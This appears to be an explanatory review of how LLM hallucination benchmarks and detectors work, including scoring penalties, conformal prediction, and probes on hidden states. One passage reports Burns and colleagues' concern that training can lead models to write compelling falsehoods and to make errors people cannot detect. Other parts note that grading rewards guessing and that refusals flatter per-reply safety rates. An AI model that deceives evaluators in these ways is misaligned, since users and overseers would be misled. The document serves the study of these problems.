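To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues tested 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives their February 2026 results for the two models they tested both with and without search. "Thinking" means the model works through the problem before it answers.

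| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

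Without search, GPT-5.2 thinking had the lowest average hallucination rate and GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 85.1 per cent. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2, though search slightly raised Claude's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's on legal cases.

The 60 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 counts true claims with wrong references as hallucinations, so it is not the share of its claims that are false. Without search, the model has to cite sources from memory. On the research questions, search reduced the share of references that failed the first check from 39 to 7 per cent, and failures of the second check fell from 84 to 30 per cent. The 60 per cent is also an equally weighted average of four rates, three measured per claim and one per reply.

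In the citation domains, later answers in a conversation contained more hallucinations, probably because the model reads its own earlier answers and builds on their mistakes. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in first answers turned up again later. In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which narrowed from broad requests to build something to small fixes.

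The judge matched the labels agreed by two postgraduate students on 97.0 per cent of references and 87.9 per cent of content judgements. This is slightly better than SAFE, but the comparison with the students' labels covers only about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

### Made-up names and made-up worlds

Grading is easier when researchers invent the subject, because they know what is true about it. In the third HalluLens task, NonExistentRefusal, the model has to describe things that do not exist. For some questions, Bang and colleagues mixed words from real names to make new ones, such as the animal name "Penapis lusitanica". For others, language models invented businesses, events and products, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused. Any description is a hallucination, and the score is the share of questions on which the model writes as though the invented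 thing were real.

GPT-4o answered as if the name were real for 66 per cent of the mixed names but only 19 per cent of the invented ones. Llama-3.1-405B did so for 11 per cent of the mixed names and 2 per cent of the invented ones. GPT-4o was the best of the 13 models at answering questions about real subjects, so a model that knows a lot can still fail to recognise that a name refers to nothing.

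Fan and colleagues found that obscure real things can be even harder for models than fictitious ones. In a separate test with short questions, models abstained more often when asked about fabricated artworks and papers than about little-known real ones. They suggest that models have seen traces of the real ones in training, which is enough to encourage a guess but not enough to produce a correct answer.

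*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) controls the whole situation that a model has to describe. It defines a hallucination as a claim that is false in a reference world, a complete record of what is there and how it changes. It also sets how much of this world the model can see and which source the model should trust if two conflict. For example, a model might see a grid of rooms containing coloured objects, along with a notice that contradicts what it has observed. The rule in that case is to trust the observation.

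The benchmark has 839 questions about such grids, 350 about chess positions and 529 about command-line sessions on a Linux computer. The questions ask what the model can see now, what it saw earlier, what an action would cause, or a combination of these. The grid and command-line sets also include questions that the model can't answer from the available information, where the correct response is to say it can't tell. Software, rather than a judge model, checks each short answer against the record, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answers wrongly.

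On the grids, GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate, at 5.0 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.9 per cent. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 28.1 per cent. Error rates differed widely between kinds of question. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4 per cent of questions about what it could see, but on 25.3 per cent of those about the effects of actions. Kimi K2.6 was wrong on 47.4 per cent of the questions about effects, despite an overall rate of 9.3 per cent.

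The grid's format also affected the rate. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 19 per cent when it read a list of objects and 40 per cent when it read a map drawn in text characters.

Researchers disagree about whether all of these errors are hallucinations. If a model wrongly predicts which door a pressure plate will open, Liu and colleagues count the error as a hallucination because the prediction is a false claim about the reference world. Fan and colleagues would call it a reasoning error, which they deliberately exclude from their definition of hallucination. HalluWorld's error rates therefore measure only partly the same thing as those of a test such as SimpleQA, which checks whether a model remembers facts.

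### How the unit changes the ranking

The choice of unit can change which model looks best. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) studies a hallucination that matters for computer security. Programmers often install ready-made software packages by typing a name that a language model suggested. If the model invented the name, an attacker can register it and publish malicious code under it.

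In April 2026, Churilov gave each of five models about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts and checked the package names in their replies against the two public registries. He published the study in May and revised the results in November. The first two columns of rates below are from his study. The last column is the second rate divided by the share of prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Prompts refused | Invented names, per package mentioned | Replies with an invented name, out of all replies | Replies with an invented name, out of replies that were not refusals |
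|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per package mentioned but the lowest per reply, mainly because it refused 31.51 per cent of the prompts. Refusals here include any reply without usable code. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't affect the first rate, but it lowers the second because it counts as a reply without an invented name. When refusals are excluded, GPT-5.4-mini has the third-lowest rate per reply.

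Neither extreme is certain, because GPT-5.4-mini's rate per package is not significantly different from those of Gemini and DeepSeek, and its rate per reply is not significantly different from Claude Haiku's. Churilov also ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, which may have affected its refusals and its errors. The prompts it answered may also not have been typical.

Grading mistakes can also affect the measured error rate. Earlier versions of the study reported GPT-5.4-mini's rate per package as 6.10 per cent. Churilov had compared the package names with outdated lists, and had counted some correct import statements as errors because a package's name can differ from the name used to import it. Correcting these problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

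An error rate per package is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular suggestion. A rate per reply is closer to the risk that a request will return an error, but refusals lower it, so a model that refuses to help looks safer.

### When should a model guess?

Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better policy.

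Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading is a major reason why hallucinations persist. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on use it, so training a model to do well on them also trains it to guess. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Vempala compares this to a school exam, where "leaving it blank guarantees a zero". The 2025 paper also gives a statistical argument that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from text. Storchan (2026) writes in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* that this argument shows a larger training set can't eliminate these errors.

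On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than a small version of GPT-5, but it hardly ever abstained and got 75 per cent of the questions wrong. The GPT-5 model abstained much more often and made far fewer errors, yet a ranking by accuracy would place it below o4-mini.

This is good evidence that accuracy hides errors, but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused them. Models from different developers guess at different rates, which would be surprising if benchmark scores were the main influence. In HalluLens, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83 per cent of the short questions and Mistral-7B only 8 per cent. Bang and colleagues suggest that such differences come from the final stages of training, where each developer makes its own choices. A model may also guess because it can't distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In AA-Omniscience's 2025 test,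 all 36 models received a prompt saying that abstaining was better than being wrong, yet all but one attempted at least 65 per cent of the questions.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs 3. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

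p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than 0.75. At 80 per cent confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average. At 60 per cent it loses 0.6 points, so the model should abstain. In general, with a penalty of k, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50 per cent for the penalty of 1 in AA-Omniscience, and would be 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

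SimpleQA's harmonic mean only partly discourages guessing. One more attempt raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The model that scored 47 per cent would therefore gain from a guess with a 24 per cent chance of being right.

When a benchmark penalises wrong answers, a model can score well by declining to answer. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, warns in the same IBM article that a model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful either. On AA-Omniscience, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 in 2025. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a limitation, though no model came close to abstaining on every question. Reporting accuracy next to the penalised score makes this strategy easy to spot.

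There is also no single correct penalty, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz, and the choice can reverse a ranking. With AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8 in 2025 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about −6. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have given Opus about −58 and Haiku about −50. Haiku would have ranked higher because it made fewer errors, although it also answered fewer questions correctly. Among the November 2026 leaders, the higher penalty would lower Gemini 4 Carbon from 54 to about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 from 46 to about 2. These recalculated scores may be unfair to the models, which might have abstained more if the prompt had mentioned the higher penalty.

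A stated threshold also helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent confident will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Changing the scoring can give developers a reason to fix this, but it doesn't provide a method. Vempala himself is wary of moving the penalty into the first stage of training, where rewarding "I don't know" might have unwanted effects on the model's writing.

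Benchmark makers have adopted parts of the proposal. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several tests into one ranking. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 dropped a mathematics test, a programming test and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and AA-Omniscience was among the replacements. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in version 5.0.1. The company grades long pieces of work more strictly. In its version of a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

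## What does the benchmark of Ye et al. (2024) measure?

The error rates and penalised scores described so far depend only on a model's answer, not on how sure the model was of it. Two models can pick the same option in a multiple-choice question even if one gives it a probability of 80 per cent and the other 35 per cent. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) report this difference alongside accuracy in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*. Their benchmark is about uncertainty, but two of its five tasks use the false answers in HaluEval.

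### Six options, two of them never correct

Each task has 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Three of the five tasks do not test for hallucination. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a scene. The other two, HaluDial and HaluSum, reuse HaluEval's dialogue replies and news summaries. In these, the model has to choose the right reply or summary over the false version that ChatGPT wrote on request.

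HaluEval has only two options per item, so Ye and colleagues added two more, chosen at random from other items. They then gave every question in all five tasks the options "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct.

A reply from an unrelated conversation is probably easy to rule out, so the difficult part of a HaluDial question is choosing between the right reply and ChatGPT's false one. A model that could only eliminate the other options and guess between these two would score 50 per cent. Choosing "I don't know" scores the same as choosing a falsehood, which is the kind of grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Models rarely chose "I don't know". Of the 17 models tested on HaluDial, Yi-6B chose it most often, on 5.7 per cent of the questions.

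The prompt ends with "Answer:". The software takes the model's raw scores for the letters A to F as the next token and converts them into six probabilities that add up to 1, without having the model write out its answer.

### From probabilities to a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these probabilities into a prediction set, which contains the options that cannot be ruled out at a chosen error rate. Ye and colleagues set the error rate at 10 per cent, so the set should contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. A model that needs larger sets to achieve this is more uncertain.

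The method needs calibration data, a group of questions with known answers. For each calibration question, it computes a score that is high when the model gave the right answer little probability. The simpler of the two scores that Ye and colleagues use is called LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifiers):

LAC score = 1 − probability of the right answer.

To set the threshold, the method sorts the scores of the n calibration questions from lowest to highest and takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate. With 19 questions and an error rate of 10 per cent, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the method answers a new question by keeping every option that scores 0.85 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

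If a model gives the six options probabilities of 0.80, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, only the first stays in the set. If another model with the same threshold gives them 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, three options stay. Both models choose the first option, so they have the same accuracy on this question, but their set sizes are 1 and 3. When no option reaches the required probability, Ye and colleagues keep the most probable one.

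The 90 per cent guarantee comes from counting positions. If the new question comes from the same distribution as the 19 calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 positions in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The score is no higher than the threshold if it falls in one of the first 18 positions, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but it fails if the new question comes from a different distribution. For example, if the threshold was calibrated on news summaries, the guarantee does not extend to conversations or to a harder set of summaries.

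The second score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), adds up the probabilities of all the options that are at least as probable as the right answer, including the right answer itself. Here are the APS scores that each option in the example would have:

| Option, by probability | First model: probability | First model: APS score | Second model: probability | Second model: APS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
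| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

APS needs its own threshold. If it were 0.92, the first model's set would have two options and the second model's four. LAC gives the smallest sets on average, but it can miss the right answer too often on hard questions and include it more often than necessary on easy ones. APS was designed to correct this, but its sets are larger.

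The benchmark uses half of each task's questions for calibration and half for testing. Ye and colleagues average the set sizes over both scores and three prompt wordings. They also report coverage, the share of test questions whose set contains the right answer. Coverage ranged from 89.6 to 95.3 per cent for the 11 models in their main comparison, so the method achieved the coverage it is meant to guarantee.

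### What a set size means

Set size measures how many options someone would have to keep to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. It depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how sure the model seems. For example, a model might always put 99 per cent of its probability on one option and be wrong half the time. Half of its LAC scores would be above 0.99, and so would its threshold. Its sets would then include options with less than 1 per cent probability and could be large, even though the model always seemed sure.

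Ye and colleagues count this as an advantage over entropy, a common measure of how widely probabilities are spread. Entropy stays the same if the probabilities of a right and a wrong option are swapped. When they used entropy to decide how many options to keep for InternLM-7B on MMLU, the sets contained the right answer 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90.7 per cent with conformal prediction. They also call semantic entropy, which measures entropy over the meanings of sampled answers, heuristic because it has no such guarantee.

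The right answer is always one of the four ordinary options, so a model with no information about which one it is would need to keep 90 per cent of them, or 3.6 on average. This figure is a useful reference point for reading the results.

### Results on the two HaluEval tasks

The main comparison covers models from 2023 and early 2024 with 6 to 14 billion parameters, so its figures are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

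| Model | HaluDial accuracy | HaluDial set size | HaluSum accuracy | HaluSum set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 73.9% | 1.94 | 49.3% | 2.37 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.8% | 2.14 | 40.8% | 3.11 |
| Qwen-7B | 64.0% | 2.51 | 32.5% | 2.92 |
| Yi-6B | 58.7% | 2.85 | 66.1% | 1.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 2.71 | 62.2% | 2.40 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.7% | 2.55 | 60.1% | 2.24 |
| InternLM-7B | 43.7% | 3.63 | 34.4% | 4.47 |
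| DeepSeek-7B | 33.5% | 3.40 | 42.2% | 3.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6% | 3.26 | 45.6% | 3.30 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.9% | 3.64 | 24.7% | 3.92 |
| MPT-7B | 24.4% | 3.59 | 24.9% | 3.66 |

Only three models scored above 50 per cent on HaluSum, and Qwen-14B, the best on dialogue, was not among them. Falcon-7B and MPT-7B performed close to chance on both tasks, with accuracy near 25 per cent and prediction sets that averaged about 3.6 options or more.

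Ye and colleagues draw three conclusions from the whole benchmark. The first is that a more accurate model can be less certain. On HaluDial, InternLM-7B was 19 percentage points more accurate than MPT-7B but had slightly larger prediction sets. They give one such pair of models for each of four tasks.

These four pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them depend on the two options that are never correct. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues also report set sizes without "I don't know" and "None of the above". In every pair, the more accurate model then has the smaller sets:

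| Task | More accurate model | Less accurate model | Set sizes with six options | Set sizes with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen-7B | Llama-2-7B | 3.26 and 3.20 | 2.78 and 3.45 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen-14B | Yi-6B | 2.02 and 1.88 | 1.54 and 1.77 |
| HaluDial | InternLM-7B | MPT-7B | 3.63 and 3.59 | 3.13 and 3.75 |
| HaluSum | InternLM-7B | Falcon-7B | 4.47 and 3.92 | 3.69 and 3.77 |

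The set sizes with and without the extra options are not consistent for some models, although Ye and colleagues consider them relatively consistent. Yi-6B's average on HaluDial falls from 2.85 to 1.99, which moves it from sixth place to second among the 11 models. Whether "I don't know" should count towards uncertainty is debatable, because the probability a model assigns to it may reflect real doubt but is not probability assigned to another false answer.

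A weaker version of the first conclusion still holds. Without the extra options, Gemma-7B is 8 points more accurate than Yi-6B on HaluDial, but its sets are slightly larger. When results are averaged over the five tasks with all six options, though, the 11 models rank in the same order by accuracy and by set size, except that InternLM-7B is seventh by accuracy and ninth by set size.

The second conclusion is that a larger model can be less certain than a smaller one. Larger models were usually more certain, and sets became smaller as the Qwen models grew from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. But on HaluDial, Qwen-72B had larger sets than Qwen-14B (2.09 against 1.94), although it was more accurate. This reversal also disappears with four options, where the sizes are 1.59 for Qwen-72B and 1.67 for Qwen-14B, but it remains on CosmosQA.

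The third conclusion is that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model that continues text into one that follows requests, tends to make models less certain. Ye and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, prompting the tuned versions in both chat format and the base model's format. The tuned Llama-2 models had larger sets than the base models in both formats and at all three sizes. Their accuracy fell in chat format, but in the base format it rose for the two smaller models. The tuned Yi and Falcon models also had larger sets in both formats. DeepSeek was a partial exception, since its larger model did not become less certain in the base format. The tendency is fairly consistent, though the evidence comes from four model families that are now old.

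### Four limits

The two scores can produce very different results for the same model. On HellaSwag, Qwen-14B had the smallest sets of the 11 models with LAC, averaging 1.01 options, but came sixth with APS, averaging 3.03. The APS sets contained the right answer 99.2 per cent of the time, far more often than the target required. Ye and colleagues respond by averaging the results from the two scores. The resulting average of 2.02 options describes neither kind of set, and it would change if they had included a third score.

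The method also needs the probability of each option, which companies that sell access to a model may not release. When it was unavailable, Ye and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each MMLU question and used the frequency of each option to estimate its probability. GPT-4 was 81.8 per cent accurate, with an average set of 1.65 options, and GPT-3.5 was 63.0 per cent accurate, with an average set of 3.05. To check the approximation, the researchers applied it to Qwen-72B, whose probabilities they could read directly. The set size was 2.43 with sampling and 2.33 without, which is close enough for a rough comparison, but sampling takes 50 times as many answers.

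The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it can fail badly for a particular kind of question. Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM-7B's MMLU results by set size. When LAC left only one option, that option was right 80.4 per cent of the time, although coverage over all the questions was 89.4 per cent. Treating a single remaining option as 90 per cent certain would therefore be overconfident. Set size still helps predict whether an individual answer is right. Averaged over both scores, accuracy fell steadily from 87 per cent for sets of one option to 13 per cent for sets of six. But Ye and colleagues use set size to compare models, and don't test it as a detector.

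The most basic limitation of HaluDial and HaluSum is that the model chooses from a list and never has to write anything. Like HaluEval, they therefore don't show how often the model would invent a false answer itself.

### Extending the method to free text

Free text has no list of options, because a model could write any number of different answers. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 10,000 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset and treated those as the options. Coverage fell to 88.9 per cent for Qwen-72B and 76.5 per cent for Falcon-7B, below the unchanged target of 90 per cent. The guarantee no longer applies because, if none of the 20 answers is right, even a set containing all of them misses the correct answer.

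Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, also start from sampled answers, but their method needs only the text. They group the answers by meaning and give each answer an uncertainty score

U = 1 − F/2 − (S₁F₁ + … + S_K F_K)/(2K),

where F is the share of samples with the same meaning as the answer, K is the number of distinct meanings, F₁ to F_K are their shares, and S₁ to S_K are their similarities to the answer, as judged by a small language model. Suppose that six of ten answers name Paris, three name Lyon and one names Nice, and that the similarity between any two different cities is 0.2. Then U is 0.59 for Paris, 0.78 for Lyon and 0.90 for Nice.

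For each calibration question, the conformal score is the U of the sampled answer that best matches the reference answer. The threshold is calculated with the same ranking rule as before. If the threshold were 0.8, the set for the example would contain Paris and Lyon.

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested seven models on four question datasets, two of them medical, with ten sampled answers per question. At a target of 90 per cent, coverage was between 90.2 and 100 per cent in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The answer sets contained between 1.03 and 4.28 answers on average. They also tested a version of the score as a detector, using five samples per question. Over five models, its average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.82, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. Both averages were lower on the medical exam questions of MedQA, at 0.65 for the score and 0.55 for semantic entropy.

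The coverage figures depend on the strong assumption that at least one of the sampled answers is right. They therefore apply only to questions that the model can answer correctly at least once in ten attempts, which excludes questions where it gives the same wrong answer every time.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, reject this assumption as unrealistic. They add the right answer to the candidates whenever the model fails to produce it. They then feed the question and each candidate back into the model, multiply the probabilities of the candidate's tokens, rescale the products to add up to 1, and apply LAC. Across six models and four datasets, coverage was between 87.1 and 96.9 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent. COPU also followed the target over a wider range of error rates than earlier methods.

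Someone with a new question can't add the right answer to the list without already knowing it, so COPU can compare models on a benchmark but can't protect a user. COPU also needs token probabilities, unlike ConU. In COPU's results, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B have the same average set size, to within 0.01, on all four datasets, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two different models.

Two papers from 2026 show how much ConU's assumption matters. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from three models with up to 9 billion parameters. On SimpleQA, the right answer was among them for only 21 to 37 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. Coverage equalled these percentages, against a target of 90 per cent, because no threshold can keep an answer that the model never gave. A larger model,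 Qwen3-32B, produced the right answer for 36.6 per cent of the SimpleQA questions.

Zhiyuan Wang, who was first author on the ConU paper, now accepts the objection. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, he, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that open-ended questions often violate the assumption. Their method first counts the calibration questions for which every sampled answer was wrong, and uses this to estimate the lowest error rate that any set of sampled answers could achieve. If all the samples were wrong for 300 of 1,000 questions, the estimate would be about 30 per cent, and the method would not guarantee any lower error rate.

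Azizi instead adds an abstention to the set when the right answer is probably missing from the samples. If an abstention counts as correct whenever the answer is missing, average coverage rises to 92.4 per cent over 29 combinations of models and datasets. But the method abstained on 46 per cent of the questions, and on average only 57 per cent of those abstentions were justified.

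## Did the benchmarks' limits drive the turn to meaning and hidden states?

Researchers who developed detectors that compare the meanings of repeated answers, or read hidden states, mostly cite the shortcomings of earlier uncertainty measures, fact-checking systems and training methods, rather than the limits of benchmarks. These detectors do address one such limit, since a user can't tell from a model's error rate on a benchmark whether a particular answer is true. But HaluEval and Ye and colleagues' benchmark both appeared after the first methods of each kind, so their limits are unlikely to have prompted this work. TruthfulQA probably contributed to one early motive, and hallucination benchmarks later supplied some of the data for testing detectors.

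### Rating a model and checking one answer

Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of a benchmark's questions wrong. If a user's question resembles those in the benchmark, the best estimate is that the model's answer has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Every other answer gets the same estimate, so the error rate, used as a detector, would have an AUROC of 0.5 (counting ties as half), no better than guessing.

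A detector has to give different answers different scores. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues define a detector as a function of the question and the model's answer. It should return 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful one, and 1 otherwise.

The design of the test data affects which detector looks best. Multiple-choice questions suit detectors that use token probabilities, because software can read the probability of each option's letter. The options normally mean different things, so a detector that groups answers by meaning has nothing to group. In free text, a model may divide its probability among many wordings of the same answer, which makes grouping useful. Kang and colleagues similarly note that older uncertainty methods assume a known list of labels.

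Benchmarks whose errors were written on request, such as HaluEval, favour trained probes over semantic entropy. Semantic entropy depends only on the answers a model samples for a question, so it gives HaluEval's right and false answers to that question the same score. A probe can score the two differently because it reads the hidden states for a particular answer. Probes also need labelled examples, and researchers can get thousands by asking a model to write false answers. A probe trained on these may learn to recognise signs that an answer was written on request instead of signs that it is false, but it would still score high on the benchmark. It would therefore be odd to turn to probes in order to get away from artificial errors.

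### Which came first?

The earliest of the well-known methods is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, without labels. Burns and colleagues used it to answer yes-no questions, and Li and colleagues include it among the white-box detectors in OpenHalDet.

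Two months later, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. SelfCheckGPT followed in March 2023. In April, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) described a probe called SAPLMA in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*. Two of the best-known later methods are INSIDE (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares the hidden states of repeated answers, and the version of semantic entropy that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature*.

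| First preprint or publication | Work | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | TruthfulQA | Benchmark |
| December 2022 | Contrast-consistent search | Method that reads hidden states |
| February 2023 | Semantic entropy, in Kuhn and colleagues' version | Method that compares meanings |
| March 2023 | SelfCheckGPT | Method that compares repeated answers |
| April 2023 | SAPLMA | Method that reads hidden states |
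| May 2023 | HaluEval | Benchmark |
| January 2024 | Ye and colleagues' benchmark | Benchmark |
| February 2024 | INSIDE | Method that reads the hidden states of repeated answers |
| June 2024 | Semantic entropy, in Farquhar and colleagues' version | Method that compares meanings |

HaluEval appeared five months after contrast-consistent search and three months after semantic entropy, so its limits can't have prompted either method. Ye and colleagues published their benchmark later still, and they cite semantic entropy as an existing approach.

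The ideas are also older than the table suggests. Kuhn and colleagues adapted a measure of uncertainty over whole sequences of text that Malinin and Gales had described in 2020. Kuhn and colleagues also discuss two 2022 papers, by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, that had already proposed training predictors on a language model's internal vectors.

TruthfulQA came out early enough that it could have influenced all of these methods, and HaluEval early enough that it could have influenced INSIDE and the *Nature* paper. The reasons researchers gave for their methods can help show whether a benchmark did influence them. This evidence is imperfect, since people usually write introductions after the work is done, but a serious complaint about a benchmark would probably appear there.

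### The reasons researchers gave

Kuhn and colleagues begin with the problem that different sentences can mean the same thing. Researchers had already developed uncertainty measures, but for image classifiers, where each output rules out the others. If a language model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", a measure based on the probabilities of whole sentences counts the split as uncertainty, even though the model isn't uncertain about the answer. Kuhn and colleagues also wanted a method that needed no labels or extra training, because trained predictors were expensive and seemed unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of data.

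This is the closest the meaning-based methods come to supporting the original claim, because fixed options were part of the problem. But Kuhn and colleagues object to uncertainty measures designed for fixed labels, not to any hallucination benchmark. For scoring, they use AUROC instead of the Brier score, a common measure for multiple-choice questions that compares a predicted probability with the actual outcome. In free text, the Brier score would require the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer, which is impractical to compute.

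Manakul and colleagues had more practical reasons for developing SelfCheckGPT. Services such as ChatGPT might not release token probabilities, which the usual uncertainty measures need. Fact-checking systems needed an external database and could check only the facts it covered, but models also hallucinate in other tasks, such as summarisation. Fact-checking could also be expensive. Expense is the least convincing reason, because SelfCheckGPT itself needs 20 extra answers for every answer it checks.

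Manakul and colleagues criticise one earlier collection of labelled hallucinations, which Liu and colleagues (2022) made by altering true texts. They warn that such data "may not reflect actual LLM hallucination". The same objection applies to most of HaluEval. This concern helps explain why Manakul and colleagues labelled sentences that GPT-3 had written, but it isn't their reason for comparing repeated answers.

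Burns and colleagues were concerned that training can lead models to make false statements. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to keep users engaged may learn to write compelling falsehoods. If people reward answers that look true, the model may learn to make errors that they can't detect. Burns and colleagues argue that making models larger probably won't solve this, and that human labels are of limited use where people can't judge the answers. They therefore looked inside the model for information about truth, regardless of what it writes.

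For the point about misconceptions, Burns and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues, which is almost certainly the published version of TruthfulQA. If so, a hallucination benchmark did contribute to the case for reading hidden states, but through a finding about models rather than a weakness in how it measured them. Burns and colleagues weren't trying to avoid fixed answer options either, since they converted all their test data into questions with two possible answers.

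Azaria and Mitchell worried mainly that people would believe false statements because models write them so confidently. They reasoned that a model needs some internal sign of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" may well explain that this is an old misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. They proposed running their probe alongside the model so that the model could mark a doubtful statement for the user or delete it and write another.

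Azaria and Mitchell present the need to check a single new answer as a problem for users and do not blame benchmarks for it. Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, similarly wanted a method that would work on new questions, including ones people may not know the answer to.

Azaria and Mitchell do complain about missing data. They needed simple statements that were clearly true or false, on several separate topics, to train the probe on some topics and test it on another. FEVER, a well-known fact-checking dataset, ties each claim to a passage and isn't divided by topic, so they built their own set of 6,084 statements. For most topics, they took true facts from a table and made false ones, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", by swapping in a value from another row.

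These false statements are as artificial as the ones ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval, because no model produced them by mistake. Azaria and Mitchell also tested the probe on statements the model generated itself, about half of which human judges labelled false. But the first version of SAPLMA learned to detect falsehoods from artificial examples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dissatisfaction with such examples led researchers to hidden states.

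### Ordinary questions as test data

Researchers could test detectors before HaluEval existed because they needed only questions with known answers, not a collection of hallucinations. A model answers the questions, software compares its replies with the answer key, and the wrong replies become the hallucinated examples. The model made these errors while trying to answer, so this approach avoids the problem of errors written on request. Unlike a fixed collection such as RAGTruth, it also lets researchers make new examples for each new model.

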